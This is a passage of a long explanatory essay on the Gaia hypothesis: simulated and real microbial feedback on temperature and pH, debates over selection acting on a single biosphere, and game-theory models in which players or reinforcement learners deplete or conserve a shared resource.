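In a single flask, a microbe that improves the environment gains no advantage over its neighbours. *Environmental regulation in a network of simulated microbial ecosystems* models several flasks that exchange some of their liquid, and there the result changes. Communities that improve their own flask grow denser, and denser communities send out more colonists. If mixing moves 1 per cent of each flask's contents, a flask of 1,000 microbes exports ten and a flask of 200 exports two. Communities that degrade their flask shrink, which leaves room for invaders. The better communities spread until the whole network has moved toward the temperature at which microbes grow best. When the modellers abruptly disturbed the environment, the microbes, on average, pushed it back.

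The colonists arrive a few at a time, so no flask receives a complete copy of another flask's community. Lenton argues that enough of a community's composition carries over for selection between communities to work, although biologists dispute how far selection can act on anything larger than an organism. The clearest evidence for selection between communities is that the network as a whole improved while the microbes' individual effects on temperature stayed diverse inside each flask, as we would expect if selection within a flask did not act on those effects.

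The improvement eventually stops, because selection between flasks favours a better temperature only while temperature limits growth. Once conditions are good enough for the microbes to eat all their food, a better temperature adds no more microbes and so no more colonists. The microbes' effects on temperature then drift at random until temperature limits growth again.

Regulation was best, and the whole network was least likely to go extinct, at intermediate rates of mixing. Very fast mixing makes the network act like one big flask, so when a community improves its surroundings, all the others benefit too. With very little mixing, surroundings differ between flasks, but a successful community can hardly spread. Adding more flasks at a given rate of mixing also made extinction less likely, because it gave the network more variety.

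In another variant, unlike those so far, the microbes that turn waste back into food grow more slowly for doing so. Cheats eat the same waste but turn it into something no microbe can eat, and they avoid this slowdown, so they grow faster than recyclers within a flask. But flasks with many recyclers hold more microbes of every kind and export more colonists than flasks that cheats have taken over. The recyclers can survive because they spread between flasks faster than cheats replace them within flasks. Lenton calls the slowdown "a debatable assumption", since eating another species' waste usually benefits the eater.

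Selection between flasks requires that conditions differ from place to place and that the harm or benefit microbes cause affects them while they are still there. Lenton and colleagues accept that this kind of selection cannot explain the regulation of a well-mixed atmosphere, or of anything that responds only after a long delay.

### Bacteria that change their own acidity

Modellers choose the side effects of their simulated microbes. To measure those of real ones, Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, isolated 119 strains of bacteria from one grain of soil weighing about a milligram. They grew the strains in a liquid containing glucose and urea, which started at a neutral pH of 7. Nearly every strain made the liquid either more acidic, lowering its pH, or more alkaline, raising it. Each whole step on the pH scale is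 a tenfold change in acidity.

The soil resisted changes in pH slightly less than the laboratory liquid did, so the shifts might be larger in nature. But sugars in soil are often more complex than glucose, and bacteria may take longer to digest them.

For the main experiments, Ratzke and Gore chose four species from a commercial collection to cover every combination of effect and preference.

| Species | Effect on pH | pH it prefers | Effect on itself |
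|---|---|---|---|
| *Lactobacillus plantarum* | Lowers it | Low | Helpful |
| *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* | Raises it | High | Helpful |
| *Pseudomonas veronii* | Raises it | Low | Harmful |
| *Serratia marcescens* | Lowers it | Slightly high, around 8 | Harmful |

They described the feedback with two equations. For one species,

dn/dt = n(1 − n/K)(e^(−(p − p_pref)²/σ²) − δ)

dp/dt = c n q(p)

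The first equation is the logistic equation with a growth rate that depends on acidity. Here n is the density of bacteria, and p is the concentration of protons, which is high when the liquid is acidic. The species grows fastest at p_pref. The width σ sets how much deviation from p_pref it tolerates, and δ is the highest death rate. Ratzke and Gore let p range from 0 to 10, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.5. An uncrowded population then grows at a rate of 0.5 at its preferred acidity, stops growing about 3.3 units away, and dies at a rate approaching 0.5 further out.

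The second equation describes how the bacteria change the acidity. The constant c is positive for species that make acid and negative for those that make alkali. The more bacteria there are, the faster the acidity changes. The factor q(p) shrinks to zero at both ends of the scale, which keeps p within its limits. When two species share the liquid, their effects on p add.

K is constant here, like the ceiling in the Flask model. Acidity determines whether a population grows toward K or dies away from it. Oddly, the crowding term in the equations slows death as well as growth when a population is near K. Ratzke and Gore treat the model's results as qualitative, and their experiments are stronger evidence.

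### Too few to survive, or too many

*C. ammoniagenes* breaks urea down into ammonia, which makes the liquid more alkaline and so better for its growth. Ratzke and Gore started cultures at a range of cell densities at pH 6, which is too acidic for the species, and moved a tenth of each culture into fresh liquid every day. Only the dense cultures raised the pH quickly enough to survive. The species therefore has a minimum viable density, below which the population dies out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

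*P. veronii* also raises the pH but grows better when it is low. Starting at pH 7 with plenty of glucose and urea, it multiplied, made the liquid alkaline and died. After the first day, Ratzke and Gore could not grow any colonies from the culture. The liquid was still cloudy, which showed that the cells had multiplied before they died. This is ecological suicide, in which a population changes its environment so much that it dies out.

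Ratzke and Gore tested whether alkalinity was killing the population by adding more phosphate buffer, a chemical that absorbs acid or alkali and so slows changes in pH. With ten times as much buffer, *P. veronii* survived. It also survived when they left out the nutrients glucose and urea, because it then had too little raw material to make the liquid strongly alkaline.

The same treatments had the opposite effect on *C. ammoniagenes*. Extra buffer raised its minimum viable density, because it took more cells to make the liquid habitable. Without added glucose and urea, it died out at pH 6 whatever its starting density, but every culture survived at pH 7. Buffering isn't a general remedy, because it limits the helpful changes a population makes to its environment as well as the harmful ones.

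### Partners and victims

When two species share a liquid, each is exposed to the acidity that both of them cause. *L. plantarum* and *C. ammoniagenes* push the pH in opposite directions, each toward its own preference. In Ratzke and Gore's experiment, whichever species started out more common drove the other extinct. When they removed the glucose and urea, the pH stayed the same and the two species coexisted.

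One species can also make the environment survivable for another. At a pH of 10.2, *L. plantarum* died alone but survived alongside *S. marcescens*, which made the liquid more acidic. The model had predicted that *S. marcescens* would then kill itself, but it survived, probably because the high starting pH kept it from acidifying the liquid too fast. Ratzke and Gore also found the reverse case, in which *P. veronii* made the liquid so alkaline that it killed both itself and *L. plantarum*.

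The model predicted that the two self-destructive species, *P. veronii* and *S. marcescens*, could each die alone but survive together, because one made alkali and the other acid. This happened only within a narrow range of conditions, and Ratzke and Gore never found it in the laboratory. They did find a weaker version with an intermediate amount of buffer, where *P. veronii* died alone but survived alongside *S. marcescens*, which could survive alone. One possible reason they did not find mutual rescue is that *S. marcescens* uses up much of the oxygen, an effect missing from the model.

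Other laboratories have found similar one-sided rescues. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a strain of *Bacillus* that, when grown alone, lowered the pH of its medium from 7.0 to 4.1 and almost entirely died out within two days. With a *Delftia* strain present, the pH stayed around 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived. Liquid in which *Delftia* had grown also helped the *Bacillus*, but less so after the researchers lowered its pH to 7.0, so *Delftia*'s effect on pH accounts for part of the rescue.

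In *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms*, Ronin, Hansen and Burmølle (2025) studied bacteria that swarm, or move together across a surface. *P. amylolyticus* covered a plate in about eleven hours and strongly acidified it within a day. After three days, a swarm on its own contained far fewer cells able to grow than a swarm mixed with a second species, *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, which raised the pH after the early drop. When the researchers held the pH at 6.7, *P. amylolyticus* did well alone, but at 5.0 even *S. maltophilia* could not rescue it. *S. maltophilia* did not grow to higher numbers in the mixed swarm, but the swarm carried it to parts of the plate that it could not reach alone.

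A stain showed that many of the cells in the three-day-old swarms were still active, although they had stopped growing, so "suicidal" is not quite the right word for these swarms. But they did not start growing again within 48 hours when Ronin and colleagues moved them to fresh liquid at pH values from 3.5 to 7.5. Although the partner had prevented the damage, correcting the acidity afterwards did not undo it.

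Two species whose effects on acidity cancel out resemble the black and white daisies. According to *Synthetic Ecosystems*, Maull and colleagues have proposed building a laboratory Daisyworld with one engineered strain that makes acid and another that makes alkali. Each strain would do better in the conditions the other creates, so whichever got ahead would help the other catch up.

### Tolerance and speed

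Whether a population survives the changes it makes to its environment depends on whether it can tolerate them and how fast they happen. In the buffering experiments, extra buffer often made little difference to the final pH, but it saved *P. veronii* by delaying the rise. The researchers moved the bacteria to fresh liquid every day, so a later rise meant fewer hours in lethal conditions.

In the model, replacing more of the liquid at regular intervals also saved the self-destructive species, unless it washed the bacteria out faster than they could reproduce. Species that had to improve their own surroundings fared worse, because every replacement removed some of the improvement.

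Survival in the single flask also depended on how quickly the microbes starved. If a temperature change only slowed their feeding, they starved gradually, their effect on the temperature weakened, and the flask had time to recover. A change that stopped feeding altogether soon killed the whole population.

Tolerance can also change if there is time. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in microbial interactions* (Mougi, 2023) models bacteria whose preferred pH evolves, with some penalty, toward the pH they live in. When two species in the model push the pH in the same direction, this evolution stops them from killing themselves. No experiment has tested that result, and the rebels in the Flask model show that the environment can change too fast for adaptation to keep up.

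The slower pH change saved *P. veronii* because fresh liquid arrived before the pH became lethal. If the bacteria had stayed in the same buffered liquid, they would probably still have reached a lethal pH, but later.

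## Earth's history: a single biosphere and the dispute over selection

Earth is the only full-scale case of living things altering the environment that limits them. Nobody can count the microbes of three billion years ago, so researchers estimate productivity, the rate at which organisms capture energy and turn it into living matter. In the deer example, productivity corresponds to the growth of the plants rather than the number of deer. By this measure, life has greatly raised the planet's carrying capacity. Researchers disagree about whether life tends to have this effect or whether it happened on Earth by luck.

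### How productivity grew

Lenton begins about 4.2 billion years ago with the last universal common ancestor, the cells from which everything now alive descends. Life at that time probably ran on hydrogen and was orders of magnitude less productive than today's. Over the next billion years or so, microbes evolved several kinds of photosynthesis. The early kinds used sunlight for energy but also needed electrons from substances such as hydrogen or dissolved iron.

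About 3 billion years ago, some microbes began taking electrons from water, which releases oxygen as waste. Water is plentiful in the sea, so productivity became limited by nutrients such as phosphorus. As microbes recycled those nutrients better, productivity probably approached today's order of magnitude by about 2.7 billion years ago. Oxygen built up in the air only later, in the Great Oxidation of about 2.4 billion years ago. Lenton sees little sign that this led to a burst of new metabolisms, since most already existed. The last large gain in productivity came from land plants, which roughly doubled the global total within the past 500 million years, raised oxygen levels and cooled the climate.

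Unlike the microbes in the Flask model, life on Earth raised the limit on how much energy it could use, because new metabolisms drew on energy that no organism had used before.

The gains also slowed over time, as they do in the Tangled Nature model. Lenton counts this in favour of the entropic hierarchy, but it is weak support because we would expect a slowdown under almost any theory. Once microbes could get energy from sunlight and electrons from water, no later metabolism was likely to have access to a much larger supply of either.

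### When life made conditions worse

Ice covered most or all of Earth in episodes near the beginning and end of the Proterozoic eon, which lasted from about 2.5 billion to 540 million years ago. Lenton cites these "snowball" episodes as examples of how life can make a planet less habitable, although he says it is unclear whether life triggered the later ones.

Researchers attribute the last three of the five largest mass extinctions to volcanoes or a meteorite. Some think the spread of land plants, which doubled the planet's productivity, helped cause the first two by changing the cycling of nutrients and carbon.

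Since then, extinction rates between mass extinctions have fallen, the number of species has risen, and the carbon cycle has become steadier. But the period with abundant animal fossils covers only about 13 per cent of the history of life, and Lenton himself finds it hard to say whether stability has increased over the whole record.

Others read the evidence less favourably. Kirchner (2003) values Gaia as a metaphor and a source of hypotheses, but thinks its supporters are too reluctant to admit that the data often refute those hypotheses. Toby Tyrrell's 2013 book makes the most detailed case that the evidence does not support Gaia, and *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) summarises it. Tyrrell argues that evolutionary innovations have been at least as likely to hinder life as to help it. A slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would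 probably be more productive, so life does not seem to be keeping temperature or carbon dioxide at the level that suits it best. The global glaciations show that temperature has not always stayed within a habitable range, and Tyrrell thinks luck played a large part in life's survival.

Gaia's defenders reply that regulation can be imperfect and still exist, and that it may have improved since the glaciations. Boyle asks how to weigh the evidence if rising diversity counts for the hypothesis but mass extinctions do not count against it, and nobody has a good answer. The claim that productivity has risen is much easier to defend than a general claim that life improves its environment.

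### Earth without life

Earth's climate might have been stable without life, so its stability alone is not evidence for Gaia. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere. After 4.5 billion simulated years, 17 of the 19 properties they compared with the pre-industrial Earth matched within measurement error. The other two, ocean acidity and dissolved carbon dioxide, were slightly outside it. They conclude that life "may not be required" to keep a planet habitable.

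The simulated climate stays habitable because of a chemical feedback. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which reacts with rock and eventually returns to the planet's interior. These reactions run faster when the planet is warmer, so as the simulated sun brightened from about 70 per cent of its present output, they removed more carbon dioxide and weakened the greenhouse effect. The gas's pressure fell from about 1 bar to 28 pascals, a roughly 3,500-fold drop.

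The close match is limited evidence for the model, because Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues fitted 16 starting values and constants to measurements of Earth's interior and tuned the clouds until the final surface temperature reached the correct value of about 14 °C. The tuned planet has clouds over only 8 per cent of its surface, which they acknowledge is probably unrealistic. They did not test the model against conditions on the early Earth, because those are so uncertain.

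Still, the model weakens the assumption that Earth needed life to stay habitable. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues call a planet habitable if its surface has liquid water. A planet could meet that standard while supporting only a thin film of microbes, so their result does not count against the evidence that life raised productivity.

### The objection from natural selection

Even if life has improved the planet, biologists want to know what could have made it do so. Doolittle recalls that Lovelock's first book on Gaia "both delighted and infuriated" him, and he published a critical review of it in 1981. Richard Dawkins made a similar case in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). Their combined argument is as follows.

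1. If life regulates the planet for its own benefit, this regulation is an adaptation, like a body's control of its temperature, and adaptations come from natural selection.
2. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, reproduce and pass on their differences.
3. There is only one biosphere, and it has no offspring.
4. Selection among the organisms inside it will not help, because those that pay a cost to keep the planet habitable will lose out to cheats.

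Dawkins thought that planetary adaptations would require a universe full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few successful ones among them. The successful planets would also have to spawn copies of their life on new planets. In a passage that Meynell and Lopez quote in *Gaia*, Doolittle emphasised that organisms might not feel the consequences of "irresponsible" behaviour for thousands or millions of years. A mutant that gained from such behaviour would have replaced its responsible relatives long before then.

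Meynell and Lopez reply that something can be an organism without belonging to an evolving population, so Earth might qualify as one. This may justify calling Earth an organism, but it does not explain where the regulation came from.

### By-products

Cheating benefits an organism only if the useful behaviour is a burden. Releasing oxygen is no extra burden to its producers, because oxygen is what remains after they take electrons from water. A mutant that stopped releasing it would have to give up that kind of photosynthesis. Lenton, whose case rests on such by-products, says that sacrifice was never part of the Gaia hypothesis.

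Lovelock (2003) adds that Daisyworld can tolerate cheats, daisies that grow but do nothing to regulate the temperature. Other critics had suggested that daisies would evolve to prefer whatever temperature they found. Lovelock answered that chemistry, rather than biology, sets the constants that tie growth to temperature. That must be true at the extremes, but organisms prefer different temperatures, so his answer cannot rule out adaptation altogether.

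The by-product explanation answers the objection about cheats, but if organisms release a substance for reasons unrelated to its effect on the planet, nothing guarantees that the effect will be good. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, argue that an account of Gaia that relies only on lucky by-products is no longer the Gaia hypothesis.

Sometimes, though, feedback provides a helpful by-product when organisms most need it. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in surface seawater stays close to the ratio in the bodies of plankton. When nitrogen runs short, only microbes that take it from the air can still grow. They multiply for their own benefit, and the nitrogen they capture later reaches other organisms. When nitrogen is plentiful, they lose their advantage. Supporters of Gaia call this regulation and critics call it a by-product, but they largely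 agree on the mechanism.

For gases that mix throughout the atmosphere, Lenton also relies on feedback from the growth of the whole community, without selection for good regulators. As in the single flask, a gas need not settle at the level that supports the most life.

### What the Price equation says about a population of one

Perhaps selection among parts of the biosphere could still shape the whole. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, makes this case using the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into two parts. In the form he prefers,

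ΔZ̄ = H²β Var(Z) + E(ΔZ)

Z is a trait, and ΔZ̄ is the change in its average. Var(Z) is how much the members differ in the trait, β is how strongly the trait affects their relative growth, and H² is how faithfully they pass it on. The product of these three is the change due to selection. E(ΔZ) is the average change within members, which biologists call transmission. According to *Price's equation made clear*, transmission includes everything except changes in how common the members are.

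A population of one has no variation, so Var(Z) and the selection term are both zero. Any change in a single biosphere therefore comes from transmission, which seems to prove the critics right.

But we can also apply the equation to the biosphere's parts. In a simplified version of Bourrat's example, a planet has four equal ecosystems, one white with an albedo of 1 and three black with an albedo of 0. The white ecosystem then doubles in size and replaces one of the black ones, so the average albedo rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The planet as a whole is a single thing that has changed colour, but across its ecosystems Var(Z) is 0.1875, β is 1.33 and H² is 1, so selection contributes 1 × 1.33 × 0.1875 = 0.25, the entire change.

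Both descriptions are correct, because the equation is true by definition. It shows that selection among parts can change a single whole, but it cannot show that this happened on Earth or that the change was for the better. Bourrat makes the same point. Selection in one ecosystem may cancel out selection in another, and the equation alone does not explain why cheats have not ruined the whole system.

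His answer to the problem of cheats relies on the planet's variety of habitats. A cheat would have to invade every habitat before the ones it exploited collapsed, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton thought that only humans might manage this. If the damage stays local, communities that ruin their surroundings die out and their neighbours move in, much as in the linked flasks. The same limit applies, and Bourrat accepts that the argument does not cover effects that span the whole planet, including those of oxygen and carbon dioxide.

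### Darwinizing Gaia

Doolittle has since become much more sympathetic to Gaia and now tries to bring it within Darwinian theory. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, an article summarising his book of the same name, Doolittle (2025) calls the obstacle "too many parents". An ecosystem that reassembles after a disaster draws its members from many earlier ecosystems, so it need not resemble any one of them. He proposes that lasting longer than others should count as a form of selection, alongside leaving more offspring.

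Lenton gives similar general conditions for selection: a set of things must vary, the variation must affect which of them become more or less common, and each must keep its properties for long enough. They don't have to reproduce, so ecosystems and nutrient cycles can qualify. He is not much concerned with whether biologists call this natural selection.

Doolittle applies the idea to clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. The last universal common ancestor presumably had rivals whose descendants all died out. Its own descendants may have lasted because they could eat one another and exchange genes. He also proposes that nutrient cycles persist by drawing in whatever organisms can carry out each step, an idea he calls "It's the song, not the singer".

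Hermida and Okasha accept that selection can work through survival alone, and that a by-product can become an adaptation. For example, when animals move away from their birthplace to avoid inbreeding, their species gains a wider range as a by-product. If species with wider ranges then survive better, the wide range has a function for the species.

But they insist that Darwinian selection requires a population. The ancestor's rivals died out too early to explain features of the biosphere that appeared much later. It is hard to tell which nutrient cycles are competing and which are cooperating. A single biosphere passing through a series of states does not fit the Darwinian pattern either. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Elliott Sober: a school class may be good at music because each child had lessons or because the school admitted only musical children. Darwinian explanations are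 of the second kind, while a biosphere that becomes more stable is like a child who has had lessons.

Arthur and Wilkinson, who support Gaia, think that Doolittle is trying to solve the wrong problem. They argue that Gaia has to be compatible with natural selection and thermodynamics but does not need to be derived from either, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without using the equations of quantum mechanics. Arthur and Wilkinson also complain that Doolittle says little about the environment and overlooks decades of modelling. For example, he and a co-author described an imaginary culture of microbes in words without mentioning the Flask model, which is similar and much more precise.

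Boyle is less willing to leave selection out. He argues that an account of Gaia without selection would not explain what is special about life, because feedback can also stabilise lifeless systems. The simulated Earth without life gives his argument some support, since it regulates its temperature through rock and carbon dioxide.

Arthur and Wilkinson have the better argument about whether Gaia must be Darwinian. A process that makes systems more stable does so whatever biologists call it. But compatibility with natural selection is an easy test to pass, since a planet whose life steadily made conditions worse could pass it too.

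### Why one history is a weak test

We could not have evolved on a planet where life died out early, so life's survival for four billion years does not by itself show that something protected it. Boyle compares asking why Earth stayed habitable to asking "why do I always see roads when I go driving?"

Suppose that life starts on 1,000 planets, does nothing to improve its surroundings, and has a 50 per cent chance of dying out in each billion years. After four billion years, it survives on about 62 of them. If life instead regulates its environment and this cuts the risk to 10 per cent per billion years, it survives on about 656. Observers on any surviving planet would find the same unbroken record of life, so they could not use that record to determine whether life had regulated their planet.

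In *Gaia as Solaris*, Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) discuss Chopra and Lineweaver's proposal that life usually goes extinct soon after it begins, because it rarely evolves fast enough to stabilise its planet. If so, the universe may contain the many dead planets that Dawkins considered improbable, and selection by survival may explain much of Earth's stability.

Hermida and Okasha illustrate a related difficulty with a coin that is slightly biased towards heads. You toss it once and it lands heads. It may have done so because of the bias or by chance, and you can't tell which from one toss. Similarly, life on Earth may have acquired a feature that improved its odds of survival and still have survived by luck.

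Lenton tries to get around this by looking at the pattern of events within Earth's history. If biospheres have no tendency to become more stable, observers should find that their existence depended on a few rare steps spread roughly evenly through time, and upheavals caused by life should show no trend in frequency. If the entropic hierarchy operates, those upheavals should become rarer. He finds the record broadly consistent with upheavals becoming rarer.

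The test is better than pointing to life's survival, but it depends on knowing which upheavals life caused, and nobody knows whether life caused the snowball episodes. Shocks from outside also changed in frequency, since meteorites struck the young Earth far more often. Observers may need a fairly calm recent past to evolve, which could make later periods look more stable even if life did nothing to calm them.

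Other inhabited planets would provide a stronger test, but none has been found yet. Stars brighten with age, so planets near the inner edge of the zone where water can stay liquid are the first to overheat. If life tends to stabilise its planet, Lenton expects astronomers to find a disproportionate number of inhabited planets near that edge, and some closer to their stars.

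## Games in which the players change the resource: from evolution to learning

In evolutionary game theory, a game is any situation in which a player's payoff depends on what other players do. Under certain conditions, the same equation describes how a behaviour spreads through a population by natural selection and how an agent learns to prefer it.

A shared pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning that many people can use it and each person's use leaves less for the others. If each herder acts in their own interest, they may overgraze it and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. Game theorists had usually modeled such situations as games with fixed payoffs. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) made the payoffs depend on the state of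 the resource.

### Two equations

In the model, a share x of the players conserves the resource and the rest deplete it. If each kind of player multiplies at a rate equal to its average payoff, x follows the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Here f_C is the average payoff from conserving and f_D the average payoff from depleting. If half the players conserve and f_C exceeds f_D by 0.2, x rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) explains that the same equation results without reproduction if players copy one another at rates proportional to the difference in payoffs.

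The state of the resource, n, runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full):

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[(1 + θ)x − 1]

θ is the amount one conserver restores divided by the amount one depleter destroys. The resource holds steady when x = 1/(1 + θ). With θ = 2, one third of the players must conserve. At 40 per cent the bracket is 0.2 and the resource improves, while at 20 per cent it is −0.4 and the resource declines.

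The payoffs complete the feedback loop between the players and the resource. The following set comes from *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026).

| Resource | Player's choice | Payoff if the other conserves | Payoff if the other depletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Conserve | 3 | 0 |
| Full | Deplete | 5 | 1 |
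| Exhausted | Conserve | 5 | 1 |
| Exhausted | Deplete | 3 | 0 |

For a resource between full and exhausted, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two halves of the table. The advantage of conserving then works out as

f_C − f_D = (1 + x)(1 − 2n)

so conserving pays better when the resource is less than half full and worse when it is more than half full. Only differences between payoffs affect x, so it does not matter that these players can earn as much from an exhausted resource as from a full one.

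### One cycle

Take θ = 2, and start with 60 per cent of players conserving and the resource half full.

1. More than a third of the players are conserving, so the resource improves. Once it is more than half full, depleting pays better and players begin to switch.
2. The resource keeps improving until the share of conservers has fallen to one third. It peaks at n = 0.75.
3. The resource now declines, but depleting still pays better until n is back to 0.5. By then only 14 per cent of players conserve.
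4. Conserving now pays better and its share recovers, but the resource goes on declining until that share reaches one third again, at n = 0.25. The resource then improves, and when it is half full, 60 per cent of players are conserving.

With these payoffs, the cycle repeats exactly. If the first 5 in the "exhausted" rows were a 6, each swing would be larger than the last. The population would alternate between nearly everyone depleting a nearly exhausted resource and nearly everyone conserving a nearly full one, staying longer near each extreme every time. This is called the oscillating tragedy of the commons. If that 5 were a 4, the swings would shrink and the system would settle with one third of players conserving.

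The reason is how much a player gains by starting a trend compared with joining one. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) name the four incentives. When the resource is full, the first player to switch to depleting it leads a gold rush and gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the last one follows the rush and gains 1 − 0 = 1. When the resource is exhausted, the first player to switch to conserving it leads an environmental movement and gains 1, and the last one follows the movement and gains 2. The product of the two incentives to follow is 2, the same as the product of the two incentives to lead, so the swings keep the same size. Changing the 5 to a 6 raises the product for following to 3, and the swings grow.

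The resource can also collapse for good, for example if depleting it has the higher payoff even when it is exhausted. In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz concludes that "idealism matters", because a small group of cooperators can change conditions for everyone. In the cycle above, though, the conservers recover without idealism, because conserving has the higher payoff when the resource is depleted.

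These equations assume an infinite population. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) simulated 10,000 individuals, and the growing swings ended when chance eliminated one of the two behaviours. The paper also simulated individuals on a grid. One large cluster of conservers grew and shrank until it died out when the resource spread instantly across the grid, but small clusters survived, moved about and divided when the resource spread slowly. As in the linked flasks of microbes, those who improved a resource did better if the improvement stayed near them.

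### Resources that renew, decay or tip

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the resource changes only because of what the players do. Many real resources also change by themselves. Fish breed and pollution breaks down. Tilman and colleagues added such processes. For a pollutant that decays, with n = 1 as the cleanest state, their equation simplifies to

dn/dt = εα(x − n)

where x is the share of players with low emissions, α is the pollutant's decay rate, and ε is the speed of the environment relative to the speed at which behaviour changes. If 60 per cent of players have low emissions, n moves to 0.6 and stops. In the earlier model, it would have continued to 1. A harvested stock that regrows behaves in much the same way.

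This makes cycles harder to sustain, because the environment must be slow and the incentives to follow must still outweigh the incentives to lead. Tilman and colleagues simulated the pollutant using the incentives from the version of the table with a 6. The system settled when the environment was fast and cycled indefinitely when it was slow. For these payoffs and α = 1, the boundary is at ε ≈ 0.065. Players overshoot in a slow environment because they keep switching long after the switch has begun to do harm, whereas a fast environment soon makes the switch unprofitable.

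Tilman and colleagues also found that the simplest fishery model does not cycle at any speed. Harvesters' profits in that model depend on the stock of fish and not directly on what other harvesters do, so following and leading are equally profitable. Cycles became possible when a harvesting method grew more efficient as more people used it, because this added a reward for following.

To model tipping points, they imagined an environment made of many parts, each of which changes state when x crosses its own threshold. If all the parts share one threshold, this becomes the model of Weitz and colleagues, which is the only case where the cycles do not depend on relative speed.

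### A growing population

The replicator equation tracks each strategy's share of the population, so it cannot show whether the population grows. Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2021), in *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population*, added logistic growth by multiplying every payoff by (1 − N/K), where N is the population size and K is the carrying capacity. In their main simulations, populations of 100 grew toward a carrying capacity of 10,000. θ was 1.5, so 40 per cent of the population had to conserve to keep the resource steady.

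Every run ended with the resource either full or exhausted, depending on where it started. As N approaches K, the difference between the payoffs shrinks to zero and players stop switching. The resource keeps changing, though, and fills if more than 40 per cent of players are conserving by then. A population that starts with mostly conservers can fill the resource even if depleting always pays better, because growth stops before the depleters take over. This result depends heavily on the assumption that crowding removes the advantage of one behaviour over another, but competition would probably continue in a real crowded population.

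The population's limit, K, is fixed in these runs. Bairagya and colleagues also describe a version in which K depends on the resource n, K = nK_max + (1 − n)K_min, so conservers raise the limit and depleters lower it. They report the same qualitative pattern for this version but do not show the results.

### Why learning can follow the same equation

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. One of the simplest methods is Cross learning, in which the agent stores only a probability for each action. Suppose an agent conserves with probability x and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After an action earns r, the agent raises that action's probability by a fraction αr of its remaining distance to 1, where α is now a small step size.

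With probability x the agent conserves, which raises x by αf_C(1 − x) on average. With probability 1 − x it depletes, which lowers x by αf_D x. The expected change is

x · αf_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αf_D x = αx(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

which is the replicator equation multiplied by α. Any single run is jumpy because rewards vary, but the jumps average out as α approaches zero. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), Börgers and Sarin were the first to prove the equivalence. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states it for games between two learners.

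The x in this equation is a probability inside one agent, whereas in evolution it is a share of a population. If half the organisms in a population always conserve and half never do, selection can act on the difference between them. But a population of Cross learners divided in the same way would not change, because an agent that never tries an action cannot learn what reward it brings. The equation can describe a whole population of Cross learners only if they are fairly similar to one another.

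### Q-learning and exploration

Q-learning is a more widely used method. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a value Q for each action, which is a running estimate of the reward, and after each try it updates the value of the action it took:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the temperature, T, sets how much the agent explores. If the value of conserving is 1 higher than that of depleting, the agent conserves 88 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, almost always at T = 0.1 and about half the time at very high temperatures.

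With small steps, and an adjustment that makes the values of rarely chosen actions change as fast as the others, x follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[f_C − f_D − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

apart from a constant that sets the speed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general form for any number of actions. The last term represents exploration and pushes x toward one half. At T = 0.5, for example, conserving must pay 1.1 more than depleting for the agent to conserve 90 per cent of the time. At T = 0 the term disappears and leaves the replicator equation.

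*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets exploration as mutation, whereas *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009) finds no direct biological analogue for it. The formulas for exploration and mutation differ, but both processes bring back behaviours that have become rare, which affects the cycle. If the Q-learning equation still holds while the resource changes, learners with T = 0.5 and the payoffs in the table eventually settle, with one third conserving and the resource at about 0.63. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for mutation in *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*. When the incentives to lead and follow balance, as they do in the table, any amount of mutation ends the cycles. When the incentive to follow is stronger, some mutation can produce stable cycles that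 avoid the extremes, and enough mutation ends them.

### Where the correspondence fails

Most of the proofs cover games in which actions affect payoffs but leave the environment unchanged, so applying them to a changing resource already goes beyond them. They also assume that agents respond only to immediate rewards. The full version of Q-learning looks ahead:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

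The agent now keeps a value for each action a in each situation s, and adds the best value available in the next situation, s′, to the reward r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one.

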